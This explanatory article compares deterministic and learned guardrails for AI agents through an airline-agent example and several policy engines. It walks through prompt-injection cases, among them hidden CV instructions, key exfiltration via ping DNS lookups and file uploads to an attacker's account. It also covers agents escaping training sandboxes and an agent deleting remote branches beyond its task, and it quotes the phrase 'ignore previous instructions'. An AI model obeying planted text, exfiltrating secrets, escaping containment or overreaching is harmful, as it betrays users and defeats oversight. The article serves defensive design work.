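# Deterministic and learned guardrails for AI agents: where each works and how to choose between them

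## What guardrails for AI agents are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as calling a tool, running a command or clicking a page. A guardrail is a check or barrier outside the agent's own reasoning that can stop, change or delay what the agent reads or does. In a deterministic guardrail, ordinary code applies a written rule and always returns the same verdict for the same input. In a learned guardrail, a trained model gives the verdict. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call the two kinds symbolic and neural, while Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, pair "deterministic" measures with "reasoning-based" ones.

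Deterministic and learned guardrails both resemble older controls. A cash machine's daily limit is a fixed rule, and a spam filter is a trained model with a threshold. Agent guardrails apply these methods to a new kind of program, one whose next step nobody wrote down in advance.

### The agent loop

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop, with a model deciding on each pass what to do next. Nobody can know beforehand how many passes a task will take. An airline's customer-service agent is a convenient example because researchers have studied one closely. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite in which a second language model plays the customer, includes an airline with a written policy.

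A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a ticket. The harness, the ordinary program that runs the model, assembles a prompt from the airline's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it first calls a tool to look up the reservation. The harness runs the lookup and adds the fare class, time of booking, insurance and flights already taken to the prompt. On the next pass, the model proposes `cancel_reservation` with the booking number, and the harness executes the call, which changes the ticket's status in the database to cancelled. On the last pass, the model writes a message to the customer confirming the cancellation. In larger systems these loops are nested, so one agent's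 action is another agent's input.

A guardrail can sit at four places in this sequence. An input guardrail checks text from the customer or a tool before the model reads it. An action guardrail checks the proposed `cancel_reservation` call before it runs. An output guardrail checks the closing message before it goes out. Finally, operating-system and network limits surround the whole process and apply regardless of what the model proposes. For example, a rule can allow the harness to connect only to the booking database.

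What a guardrail can prevent depends on where it runs. An output check on the airline's agent runs on the confirmation message, after the ticket has been cancelled, so it can't stop the cancellation. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* warns that in the company's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. A check that must cover every cancellation therefore belongs next to the cancellation tool.

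### What can go wrong

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, in order to divert the agent from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. The airline's agent would face the same danger if it read medical certificates that customers upload to support a refund.

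Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and no part of that text has a protected status. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

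Agents also do harm when no attacker is present. An honest mistake is a harmful action that follows from a wrong belief. For example, Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to email Mike about a project update and may write to the wrong Mike. In overreach, the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a guardrail for its coding agent, describes a case from an internal incident log. A user wanted old branches (parallel versions of the code) cleaned up, and the agent set about deleting branches on the remote server. Similarly, the airline's agent might issue a compensation voucher nobody requested.

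Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. A check on actions can work without identifying the cause, since a deletion does the same damage whatever led to it. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions helps only against prompt injection.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a guardrail

The obvious way to keep the airline's agent within policy is to write the policy into the system prompt. *τ²-Bench* does this with a template that has a slot for the whole policy document. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the airline's cancellation rules, including a warning that the booking software does not check them and that the agent must. Such an instruction is text read by the same model it is meant to restrain, and a prompt injection enters the same context. It is neither a deterministic guardrail,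 because no code compares the action with it, nor a learned one, because no separate model gives a verdict.

Models do follow such instructions much of the time. Hong and colleagues found that agents broke at least one rule that code could have enforced in 52% of airline runs with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5, although both models had the full policy in their prompts. Both models are old by now, and the drop suggests that newer ones do better still. But even with a lower rate, instructions alone don't reliably prevent violations. Steinder and Franke write that the platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request."

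A breach may also occur without triggering an error. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the airline tasks with a small model, GPT-4o mini. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

### The two kinds defined

A deterministic guardrail extracts fixed features from a proposed action and applies a written predicate, a condition that is either true or false of those features. Reddy and colleagues write theirs as a function:

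g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turns the airline's cancellation policy into rules of this sort. The code rejects a cancellation if the agent has not first looked up the reservation, or if the passenger has already flown part of the trip. It also requires at least one of four conditions: the ticket is in business class, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the customer booked within the past 24 hours, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

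A learned guardrail computes a score and compares it with a threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) formalizes this as a judge that computes a score s from the history of the run and the proposed action, then flags the action when s ≥ θ. Someone has to choose θ, and a lower value catches more harm but also blocks more harmless work.

In the other common design, a language model gives a verdict in words. The *Guardrails* documentation for LangChain, an open-source agent framework, has an example in which a second model is asked to reply SAFE or UNSAFE to the agent's answer, and code withholds the answer if the reply is UNSAFE. Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to actions. A classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether to block the next call. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, according to its article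 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The two kinds differ in whether people can tell from reading a guardrail which actions it will flag, as anyone can with the cancellation rule. A classifier with frozen weights may return the same score every time, but it is still a learned guardrail because nobody can tell from its weights which actions it will flag.

### What "deterministic" does not mean

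A deterministic guardrail gives the same verdict on the same input every time, but that verdict can be wrong. LangChain's sample guardrail blocks any request that contains "hack", "exploit" or "malware", even inside a longer word. It therefore blocks a question about a hackathon but allows a request to break into a database if the request avoids those three strings. Reddy and colleagues checked their own rules against the correct solution to each airline task. Their cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while a baggage rule blocked 42 calls, 40 of them by mistake.

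So the guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check, the rule is right, and the facts the rule uses are trustworthy.

Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation, a principle older than the field of AI agents (*NOMOS*, 2026). It can lapse unnoticed. For example, the software of Reddy and colleagues executes the call if the rule's code crashes, which avoids needless blocks but loses the guarantee in those cases. The second condition depends on translating the policy accurately into a rule. One rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the preceding conversation, so a "yes" about one reservation satisfies the rule for another.

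In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The rule takes its facts from the database and ignores what the customer claims. Reddy and colleagues report that the agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the rules, and in at most one of 16 without them. The insurance clause offers weaker protection. If a customer cites illness, the airline's database probably holds nothing that could confirm it, so the rule has to rely on the customer's claim.

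### Mixed cases

Many systems use a model to write rules or to run them, and the difference matters a good deal. *NOMOS* aims to compile written policies automatically into fixed checks on tool calls, which code then enforces. Hong and colleagues count a guardrail as probabilistic whenever a language model generates its rules. That seems too strong for a rule that a model wrote once and a person then reviewed. Like a rule written by a programmer, it may be wrong, but it gives the same verdict on the same input and anyone can read it. Their label does fit GuardAgent, in which a model writes new checking code for each request, leaving little chance for anyone to review the code before it takes effect.

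A fixed rule that depends on a model's label inherits the model's errors. In Ray's example, an email assistant must never send personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. The recipient lookup is exact, but a model has to judge whether the message contains personal data, so the rule misses any personal data the model misses.

If a guardrail uses a model anywhere between the proposed action and the verdict, then for practical purposes that model's errors can make the verdict wrong. This dependence can be easy to overlook. *NOMOS* describes VeriGuard as formally verifying its policy code in advance but using a language model at every check to map the agent's data onto the code's inputs. The proof does not cover that mapping.

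### Counting errors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the airline's agent proposes 1,000 tool calls in a day, 20 of them harmful and 980 harmless. A guardrail blocks 15 of the harmful calls and 49 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful calls that it lets through, is 5 in 20, or 25%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless calls that it blocks, is 49 in 980, or 5%. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 15 in 64, or 23%. Most of the blocks are mistaken, despite the low false positive rate, because harmful calls are rare. Reddy and colleagues used precision in their audit.

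Small miss rates add up over a long task. In the invented day, one call in 200 is harmful and gets through. If calls were independent, the chance that a task of 30 calls includes at least one such miss would be 1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰, or about 14%, using a formula in Ray. Real calls are not independent, because an attacker who gets past the guardrail once will repeat the trick, and an agent that is blocked changes its next move.

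Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the guardrail in place. If the agent completed 150 of the same day's 200 legitimate requests, utility was 75%. False positives tend to lower utility, but utility cannot be calculated from them, because an agent may find another route after a wrong block or may give up. A correct block can also raise utility. In the airline tests of Reddy and colleagues, the agent completed more tasks with the rules than without them, perhaps partly because each rejection came with a reason that the agent could act on.

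### Closed and open environments

An environment is closed when one party controls the agent's tools, the identities it acts under, its data sources and its outgoing connections. It is open when the agent meets content, services or other agents that its operator does not control. The airline's agent works in a closed environment because its tools reach only the airline's own database. Customers can type anything, but the airline controls every action their messages can trigger. If the same agent starts to search hotel websites for stranded passengers or negotiate with another airline's agent, its environment becomes open to that extent, even though the model and vendor are the same.

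This distinction resembles the one Hong and colleagues draw between domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope and only the tools for it, and general-purpose agents with broad tools. The two distinctions don't always match, since an agent that only summarises incoming email has a narrow scope but constantly reads text from strangers. A deployment can also be closed in one part and open in another. Even after the agent reads a stranger's web page, the airline still controls the cancellation tool, and a fixed check on that tool works as before.

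## Which environments allow a hard boundary

Before writing a rule that allows no exceptions, a developer has to check whether the environment can support one. Because a deployment can be closed in one part and open in another, it makes sense to check each kind of action separately. For a cancellation, a purchase or a file upload, the developer asks four questions:

1. Does every route to the action pass an enforcement point that the developer controls?
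2. Does the request arrive there in machine-readable form, as typed arguments and not as free text or pixels?
3. Can the developer state the rule before knowing the task?
4. Are the facts that the rule needs, such as who is asking and where the data came from, trustworthy?

The airline's rule against cancelling a partly flown ticket meets every condition for a hard boundary. The harness runs every cancellation, the booking number is a typed argument, the policy is the same for every customer, and the flight records come from the airline's own database. Few actions outside such systems meet all of these conditions.

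### Does every route pass a controlled point?

An enforcement point is a place where an action must pass through software that can refuse it. If the agent has another route, it can ignore the rule. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), which presents a controller for tool-using agents, notes that an agent with its own credentials for an outside service can bypass the controller by calling that service directly. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company changes supplier, warns that a coding agent with broad command-line or network access may reach systems without going through the supervising software. A sandbox that the agent configured itself doesn't prevent this.

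A developer can also guard one tool and overlook another with the same effect. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that blocking a browser agent from opening a site directly achieved little, because the agent could search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a more damaging case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether a machine responds. `ping` first looks up the machine's name in DNS, the internet's directory. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would then send the key to the attacker's server.

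For this reason, *Metis* (2026), another design for controlling tool calls, holds that a gate must report which paths to an effect it covers. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends forcing all tool calls through the check with operating-system and network controls, "not by convention". In practice, that means removing the agent's direct connections and credentials.

The check must also start before anything else runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes flaws in Claude Code that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In one, a command in a downloaded project's settings file would run at startup, before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the folder.

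### Is the request machine-readable?

Code can compare an amount with a limit or a recipient with a list. In Ray's example, an email assistant that also makes payments has three rules, and code can enforce two of them. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs only a running total and a trusted clock, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access needs only a record of the revocation. The third rule, which bans sending personal data to strangers, needs a model.

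Browser agents show the difficulty most clearly because they act by clicking and typing. A check on their tools may receive only "click at (246, 1023)", which could open an email or delete it, depending on the page and the screen resolution. The policy concerns purchases and deletions, but the check receives only coordinates. Security researchers call this a semantic gap.

The developer can sometimes close the gap by checking the browser's requests instead of the agent's clicks. Meng and colleagues observe that a click with consequences on a website ends in an HTTP request, a structured message from the browser to the site's server. For example, a particular request to the code-hosting site GitLab adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it, and the browser can block that request. But somebody first has to work out what each request does. Meng and colleagues propose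 that websites publish this information in an "agent sitemap", so the method depends on cooperation from sites that the agent's developer doesn't run.

Steinder and Franke use "semantic gap" more broadly, to mean the difference between what existing platforms can enforce and what agents need. Policy tools for cloud computing evaluate structured objects, such as a request to start a container. Guardrails for agents have to evaluate prompts, tool arguments and outputs in ordinary language. No formal policy language exists for these yet, so current products use classifiers, which make mistakes. For example, an agent might read "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and call `delete_records` with a wildcard, a symbol that matches every record.

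The argument is strong, but it applies to only part of this example. Code can easily detect and refuse the wildcard, but it can't determine whether the user's phrase authorised the deletion. A developer can therefore set a hard rule against all bulk deletions, but it will also block the ones users want.

### Can the developer state the rule before knowing the task?

The maker of a phone app can choose its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of jobs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a general-purpose agent has no developer in that position. The user types a task, which may change during the conversation. Steinder and Franke add that no one can declare an agent's full list of permissions at deployment if the agent discovers and calls new services as it works.

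Some rules don't depend on the task. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a spending rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about those between $100 and $500, whatever the agent is buying. They contrast this with an agent that sends an email after reading a document. The user may have asked for that, or an attacker may be stealing the contents. A simple rule has to treat both cases alike, by allowing them, blocking them or asking the user every time. They also say that comprehensive policies for "vast action ecosystems" are complex to define and hard to scale, because the writers must anticipate contexts as well as actions.

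One compromise is to write a set of rules in advance and let a model choose among them when it receives a task. Meng and colleagues tested this with browser agents, and leading models selected and filled in the rules with over 94% accuracy. When the model chooses the wrong rule, however, the browser enforces that rule every time.

A few rules cannot be fully enforced by a hard boundary, even when the developer can state them precisely. Ray proves that a gate which must immediately allow or block each irreversible action can fully enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which any violation becomes definite at a particular step. "Never transfer more than the cap" is a safety property, but "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not, because the confirmation still lies in the future when the agent proposes the payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation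 may never come, but blocking it also stops agents that would have sent one.

### Are the facts trustworthy?

A policy engine, the software that checks proposed tool calls against written rules, usually has to get its facts from elsewhere. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that gives agents narrow, signed permissions, takes its labels for data sources from the deployment's configuration and never from the model. Its guarantee still depends on those labels, and the system cannot compensate for a source wrongly marked as trusted. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a model for agents that delegate work to each other, likewise assumes reliable records of identity and delegation. Both assumptions are reasonable inside one company, but between parties that don't know each other, establishing those facts may take most of the effort.

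The origin of data is especially hard to establish once a language model has processed it. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor can record what the agent reads and sends, but not how the model turned one into the other. The monitor also can't rely on the agent's own account, because a compromised agent could name any source.

Anthropic describes a leak from Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, in which the network filter checked where files were being sent but not whose account would receive them. The filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork needs to function. An attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

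What a company knows about a tool can also become outdated. The company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and lock its version, but the owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after the company approves it.

### Six environments compared

The table applies the four questions to six common environments. The answers are judgements about typical deployments, and a single design choice, such as giving the agent a password, can change the answers for an environment.

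| Environment | Every route controlled? | Machine-readable? | Rule possible before the task? | Facts trustworthy? | Hard boundary available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business agent with a fixed tool list | Yes, if it has no other credentials | Tool arguments yes, messages no | Mostly | Company records yes, customers' claims no | Rules on each tool call |
| Code run in a hosted container | Yes, at the container's edge | Files and connections yes, the code's purpose no | Yes for reach, no for purpose | Destination yes, account behind it not always | Limits on files, processes and network |
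| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Only inside a sandbox it can't reconfigure | System requests yes, their purpose no | Partly | Mixed, since much of the code comes from strangers | Limits on writable folders and network |
| Desktop assistant for office workers | Mostly, but add-on tools need separate checks | Files and destinations yes, document contents no | Folder limits yes, proper use of contents no | User's identity yes, origin of documents often no | Connected folders and approved destinations |
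| Browser agent | Yes at the network request, no at the click | Only where someone has documented the site's requests | Rarely | Site address yes, text on the page no | Permitted sites and documented requests |
| Agent dealing with other companies' services | Only on the developer's own side | Structured messages yes, negotiation no | Spending and rate limits yes, fair dealing no | Only with a shared identity scheme | The agent's own tools, budget and rate of action |

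The developer of a coding agent can control how its actions reach the operating system without being able to write rules for all of them. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, while the agent's tools run. A fixed profile handles common cases, such as running a trusted system program, and a language model judges whether any other request is necessary and safe. The enforcement point is hard because the operating system doesn't carry out a refused request, but a learned model makes many of the decisions.

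The desktop assistant's boundary has become stronger as its work has moved off the desktop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run by default in temporary sandboxes on the company's servers. All outgoing traffic passes through an intermediary program (a proxy) that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. A desktop application checks each request for files on the user's computer and opens only the folders that the user has connected.

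The protection described in the business agent's row can weaken even if its developer changes nothing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that a service built for human customers may end up dealing with their AI agents instead. The company's checks on its own tools still work, but the company now faces an agent it doesn't govern.

### Do hard boundaries need a walled ecosystem?

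For rules about the meaning of an action, hard boundaries work mainly inside walled ecosystems, where one organisation controls everything the agent touches. Deterministic enforcement can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but by itself it can't stop the agent from sending too much information to an approved one, as *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) observes. A narrow setting helps because the developer can list the fields the agent is allowed to send.

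The claim also holds for systems the developer doesn't run. In the open settings that Reid and colleagues describe, a company may not know whom the other agent represents, or even whether it is dealing with an AI. They advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile. Some rules can still work between organisations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which tested enforcement in a simulated society of agents, concludes that each party can check an exchange against rules about its form as it happens. The models and monitoring have to handle harms that depend on how a permitted action is interpreted.

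Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon reviewed how researchers test agents, and their findings appear to support the claim more generally. They searched a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 on benchmarks (standard test suites) for the safety or security of agents that use tools. The search returned 553 papers, or 413 after they removed work on robotics and similar topics. A language model then screened titles and abstracts, and its decisions closely matched a researcher's labels on a sample of 100. The researchers inspected the remaining 301 papers by hand, kept 80 benchmarks, and classified each by the kind of agent it tests and any rules it sets for the agent's behaviour.

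| Rules set by the benchmark | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None stated | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules for all tasks | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks only | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

When a benchmark has no stated rules, the agent must apply common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent should refuse to forge a passport, though nothing in its instructions puts safety above obedience. What counts as common sense also varies between benchmarks. In one, the agent should always ask before sharing private information, while in another it should judge whether sharing suits the social context.

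Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents have general verifiable rules, while none of the 55 for general-purpose agents do. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since five benchmarks picked at random from the 80 would all be domain-specific only about once in 450 tries. However, four of the five test customer-service agents, so they are hardly independent evidence. The other 20 domain-specific benchmarks have no such rules, which suggests that a narrow domain makes rules easier to write but doesn't by itself lead people to write them. In two further studies, the group examined which rules code can enforce and what happens when it does.

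Benchmarks are also an imperfect proxy for deployments because they reflect researchers' interests, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A bank has lawyers, auditors and a refund policy, which give it more reasons to write rules than a benchmark designer has. The review is also limited as support for the walled-ecosystem claim because it counted requirements on the agent's behaviour, such as "don't cancel a flown ticket". An operator can cut off an agent's network access without giving it any instructions, so the count of zero among general-purpose benchmarks is very weak evidence about that kind of limit.

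An operator can set hard limits on an agent's own process, because capping a program's files, memory, connections and running time doesn't require knowing what the program is for. Even Steinder and Franke, who argue that existing platforms fall short for agents, accept that standard cloud isolation still separates one agent's container from another's. In an open environment, the operator can still restrict the agent's tools and cap its rate of action and resource use, two controls that Reid and colleagues recommend.

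A security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why such limits matter when the task is open-ended. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had supplied the instructions, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the password file out of reach or blocking the outgoing message, neither of which requires knowing what the user is working on.

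These limits also restrict what the agent can do. Anthropic's chat product runs code in a container that disappears after each session, so there is little to damage, but the agent has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. Every folder or connection the operator adds makes the agent more useful but also gives it more to misuse if it is compromised.

Process limits can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The sandboxes restricted direct internet connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages that made outside requests on their behalf and let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for one another. The paper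 attributes the failure to incomplete control of these routes and doesn't take it as proof that containment can't work, though it says containment is difficult to build around large, general-purpose services. An operator who allows such a service therefore needs to find out which addresses it will contact for the agent and whether other agents can see what one agent writes there.

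## Enforcing rules on tool calls in a closed system

When one party controls an agent's tools and data, a deterministic guardrail naturally belongs directly in front of each tool. A policy engine there allows each proposed call, blocks it or asks a person. The engine is simple and fast. It is harder to tell how much of a written policy can be enforced in code, and how much legitimate work the enforcement prevents.

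### How a policy engine handles a call

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe an attack on an agent that handles refunds. A customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints the server's environment variables, which can include secret keys. If the model complies, it proposes a $10,000 refund. A policy engine would handle that call as follows:

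1. The harness sends the proposed call to the engine instead of running it.
2. The engine looks up the facts its rules need, such as the price of the order, in a source it trusts.
3. It evaluates the rules against the call's arguments and these facts.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.
5. If it blocks the call, it returns a reason, so that the agent can propose something else.

The lookup keeps false claims in the conversation from affecting the verdict. The engine in *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. If the agent wrongly concludes from planted text that the user has approved a transfer, the engine still has no record of an approval.

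The spending rule of Díaz and colleagues, with its limits of $100 and $500, uses all three verdicts. A shop could apply the same limits to refunds:

```
when the agent calls refund(order_id, amount):
    order = look up order_id in the shop's database
    if order is missing or order.customer is not the logged-in customer:
        BLOCK "This customer has no such order."
    left = order.paid - order.already_refunded
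    if amount <= 0 or amount > left:
        BLOCK "The refund must be between $0 and {left}."
    if amount > 500:
        BLOCK "This agent cannot refund more than $500."
    if amount >= 100:
        ASK a member of staff
    ALLOW
```

This rule blocks the $10,000 refund and returns $149 to the agent as the maximum it can pay. If the agent then proposes $149, a member of staff decides whether to approve it. The decision goes to staff rather than the customer because a dishonest customer would approve the refund.

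The demonstration code that Saboo and Dong print has no such lookup and only searches text for fixed strings. A check on incoming messages looks for six phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". Their own example attack contains "Ignore all previous instructions", which matches none of the six, so it reaches the model. A second check stops the attack by blocking any database command that contains "update orders" but not "149.00". Without trusted facts to compare against, this check would also block a correct $80 refund on an $80 order, and it would allow a $10,000 refund if "149.00" appeared anywhere else in the command.

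Agents usually adjust when they are told why a call was blocked. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that, for rules about the order and number of calls, agents repeated a blocked call less than 1.1% of the time after a warning. Retrying added about six tool calls per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for a small Gemma model. Some agents never recover. In one airline task from Reddy and colleagues, the agent kept triggering the same rule and failed all five attempts.

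### Six kinds of check

The refund rule compares arguments with stored facts, which is the commonest way to enforce a requirement in code. Hong and colleagues distinguish six ways, and illustrate them with an airline agent:

| Kind of check | What the code does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares a call's arguments with known facts | Before cancelling, check that the ticket belongs to this customer |
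| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong form | Accept only a valid airline tool call or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Checks the order of events | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Controls where data can go | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without relying on the model to ask | Require a yes before cancelling |
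| Response template | Replaces the model's reply with fixed text | Show a standard summary after cancelling |

A customer's "yes" to one change should not authorise another, so confirmation needs more care than the table suggests. In *NOMOS*, each confirmation covers only one attempt at a change. If the attempt fails, the customer has to approve again before the agent can retry.

How the developer phrases a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. If nobody has checked an order for fraud, "Block the refund if the order is marked as fraudulent" lets the refund through, while "Block the refund unless the order has passed a fraud check" stops it. *NOMOS* therefore favours the "unless" form for requirements about confirmation and authorisation.

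### What policy languages add

A programmer can write all these checks in ordinary code, as Reddy and colleagues did. A policy language separates the rules from the rest of the program, so a compliance officer can read them and software can analyse them.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an action to enforce. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the action is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider its plan. Evaluating a rule's conditions takes one to three milliseconds, while the agents tested ran for about 10 to 25 seconds.

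*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a general assistant's need for different permissions for each task. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool with particular arguments. The engine checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

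Letting a model change the rules is risky, because the model may have just read an attacker's text. Progent therefore compares every new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when it allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison. Any wider policy needs approval.

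For example, suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack. Adding the Slack tool widens the policy, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits posts to that recipient. If the agent then encounters a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, adding the email tool would widen the policy again, and the approver can refuse.

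Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a suite in which planted instructions try to divert agents from office, banking and travel tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every wider policy approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

However, the initial policy depends on what the user says. *NOMOS* re-ran Progent on the banking tasks with a small open model, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Most of the successes came from two bill-payment requests that did not name the account to pay, so the policy could not restrict the recipient and allowed the attacker's account number. *NOMOS* instead uses fixed rules compiled from a written bank policy. They allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, and they stopped every payment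 to the attacker. The comparison deserves some caution because *NOMOS* presents a rival system, but its explanation of the successful attacks is convincing.

Commercial engines now offer similar rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made one generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product's documentation, describes a gateway that intercepts each tool request and checks it against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS says the engine allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, so an engine without rules blocks everything. A single unconditional "forbid" rule therefore works as an emergency stop, as described in AWS's *policy common patterns*. The engine protects only tool traffic that customers route through the gateway.

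Plain Cedar rules cannot depend on earlier events in a session, so AWS supports a second language, Dogwood, which can require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. A Dogwood rule can also use a score from a content-safety model, but then the model's errors can make the verdict wrong. Microsoft's open-source counterpart, the Agent Governance Toolkit, allows, denies or requires approval for every call, according to the company's *Securing MCP: A Control Plane for Agent Tool Execution*. Microsoft reports a delay of less than a tenth of a millisecond.

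AWS also lets developers write rules in English. Software translates them into Cedar and looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks can miss some translation errors. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it is `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid, so only a comparison with the English sentence would reveal the mistake.

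### How much of a policy can code enforce?

After reviewing benchmarks, Hong and colleagues studied individual requirements. They chose two benchmarks whose policies state checkable rules, τ²-Bench's airline domain and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They also used MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with medical records. It had no such policy, so language models wrote one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements, and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more.

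The researchers first set aside sentences that were not requirements on the agent, such as "User's profile contains their email". They then judged whether any of the six kinds of check could enforce each remaining requirement. The checks could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Four simple kinds of check (API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates) covered 95% of the 93. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

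These figures are encouraging for developers, since most of the work is comparing a few fields before a tool runs, but the total depends heavily on the mix of policies. The share is 86% (59 of 69) for the two policies that came with their benchmarks and 60% for the machine-written one, and a hospital's real policy might give a different figure. The researchers also did not build all 93 checks. Ten of the medical ones needed expertise they lacked, such as knowing which units are right for each drug. The count also weights every requirement equally, so it does not show whether the missing 26% includes the most important ones.

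The requirements that resisted rules were of four kinds:

- Tone: a medical assistant should remain neutral.
- No fabrication: the airline's agent should give only information that came from the customer or the tools.
- Procedure: the agent should ask for the customer's details before the trip details. Code can put tool calls in order, but these steps are questions in a conversation.
- Common sense: the agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Someone has to decide what counts as asking.

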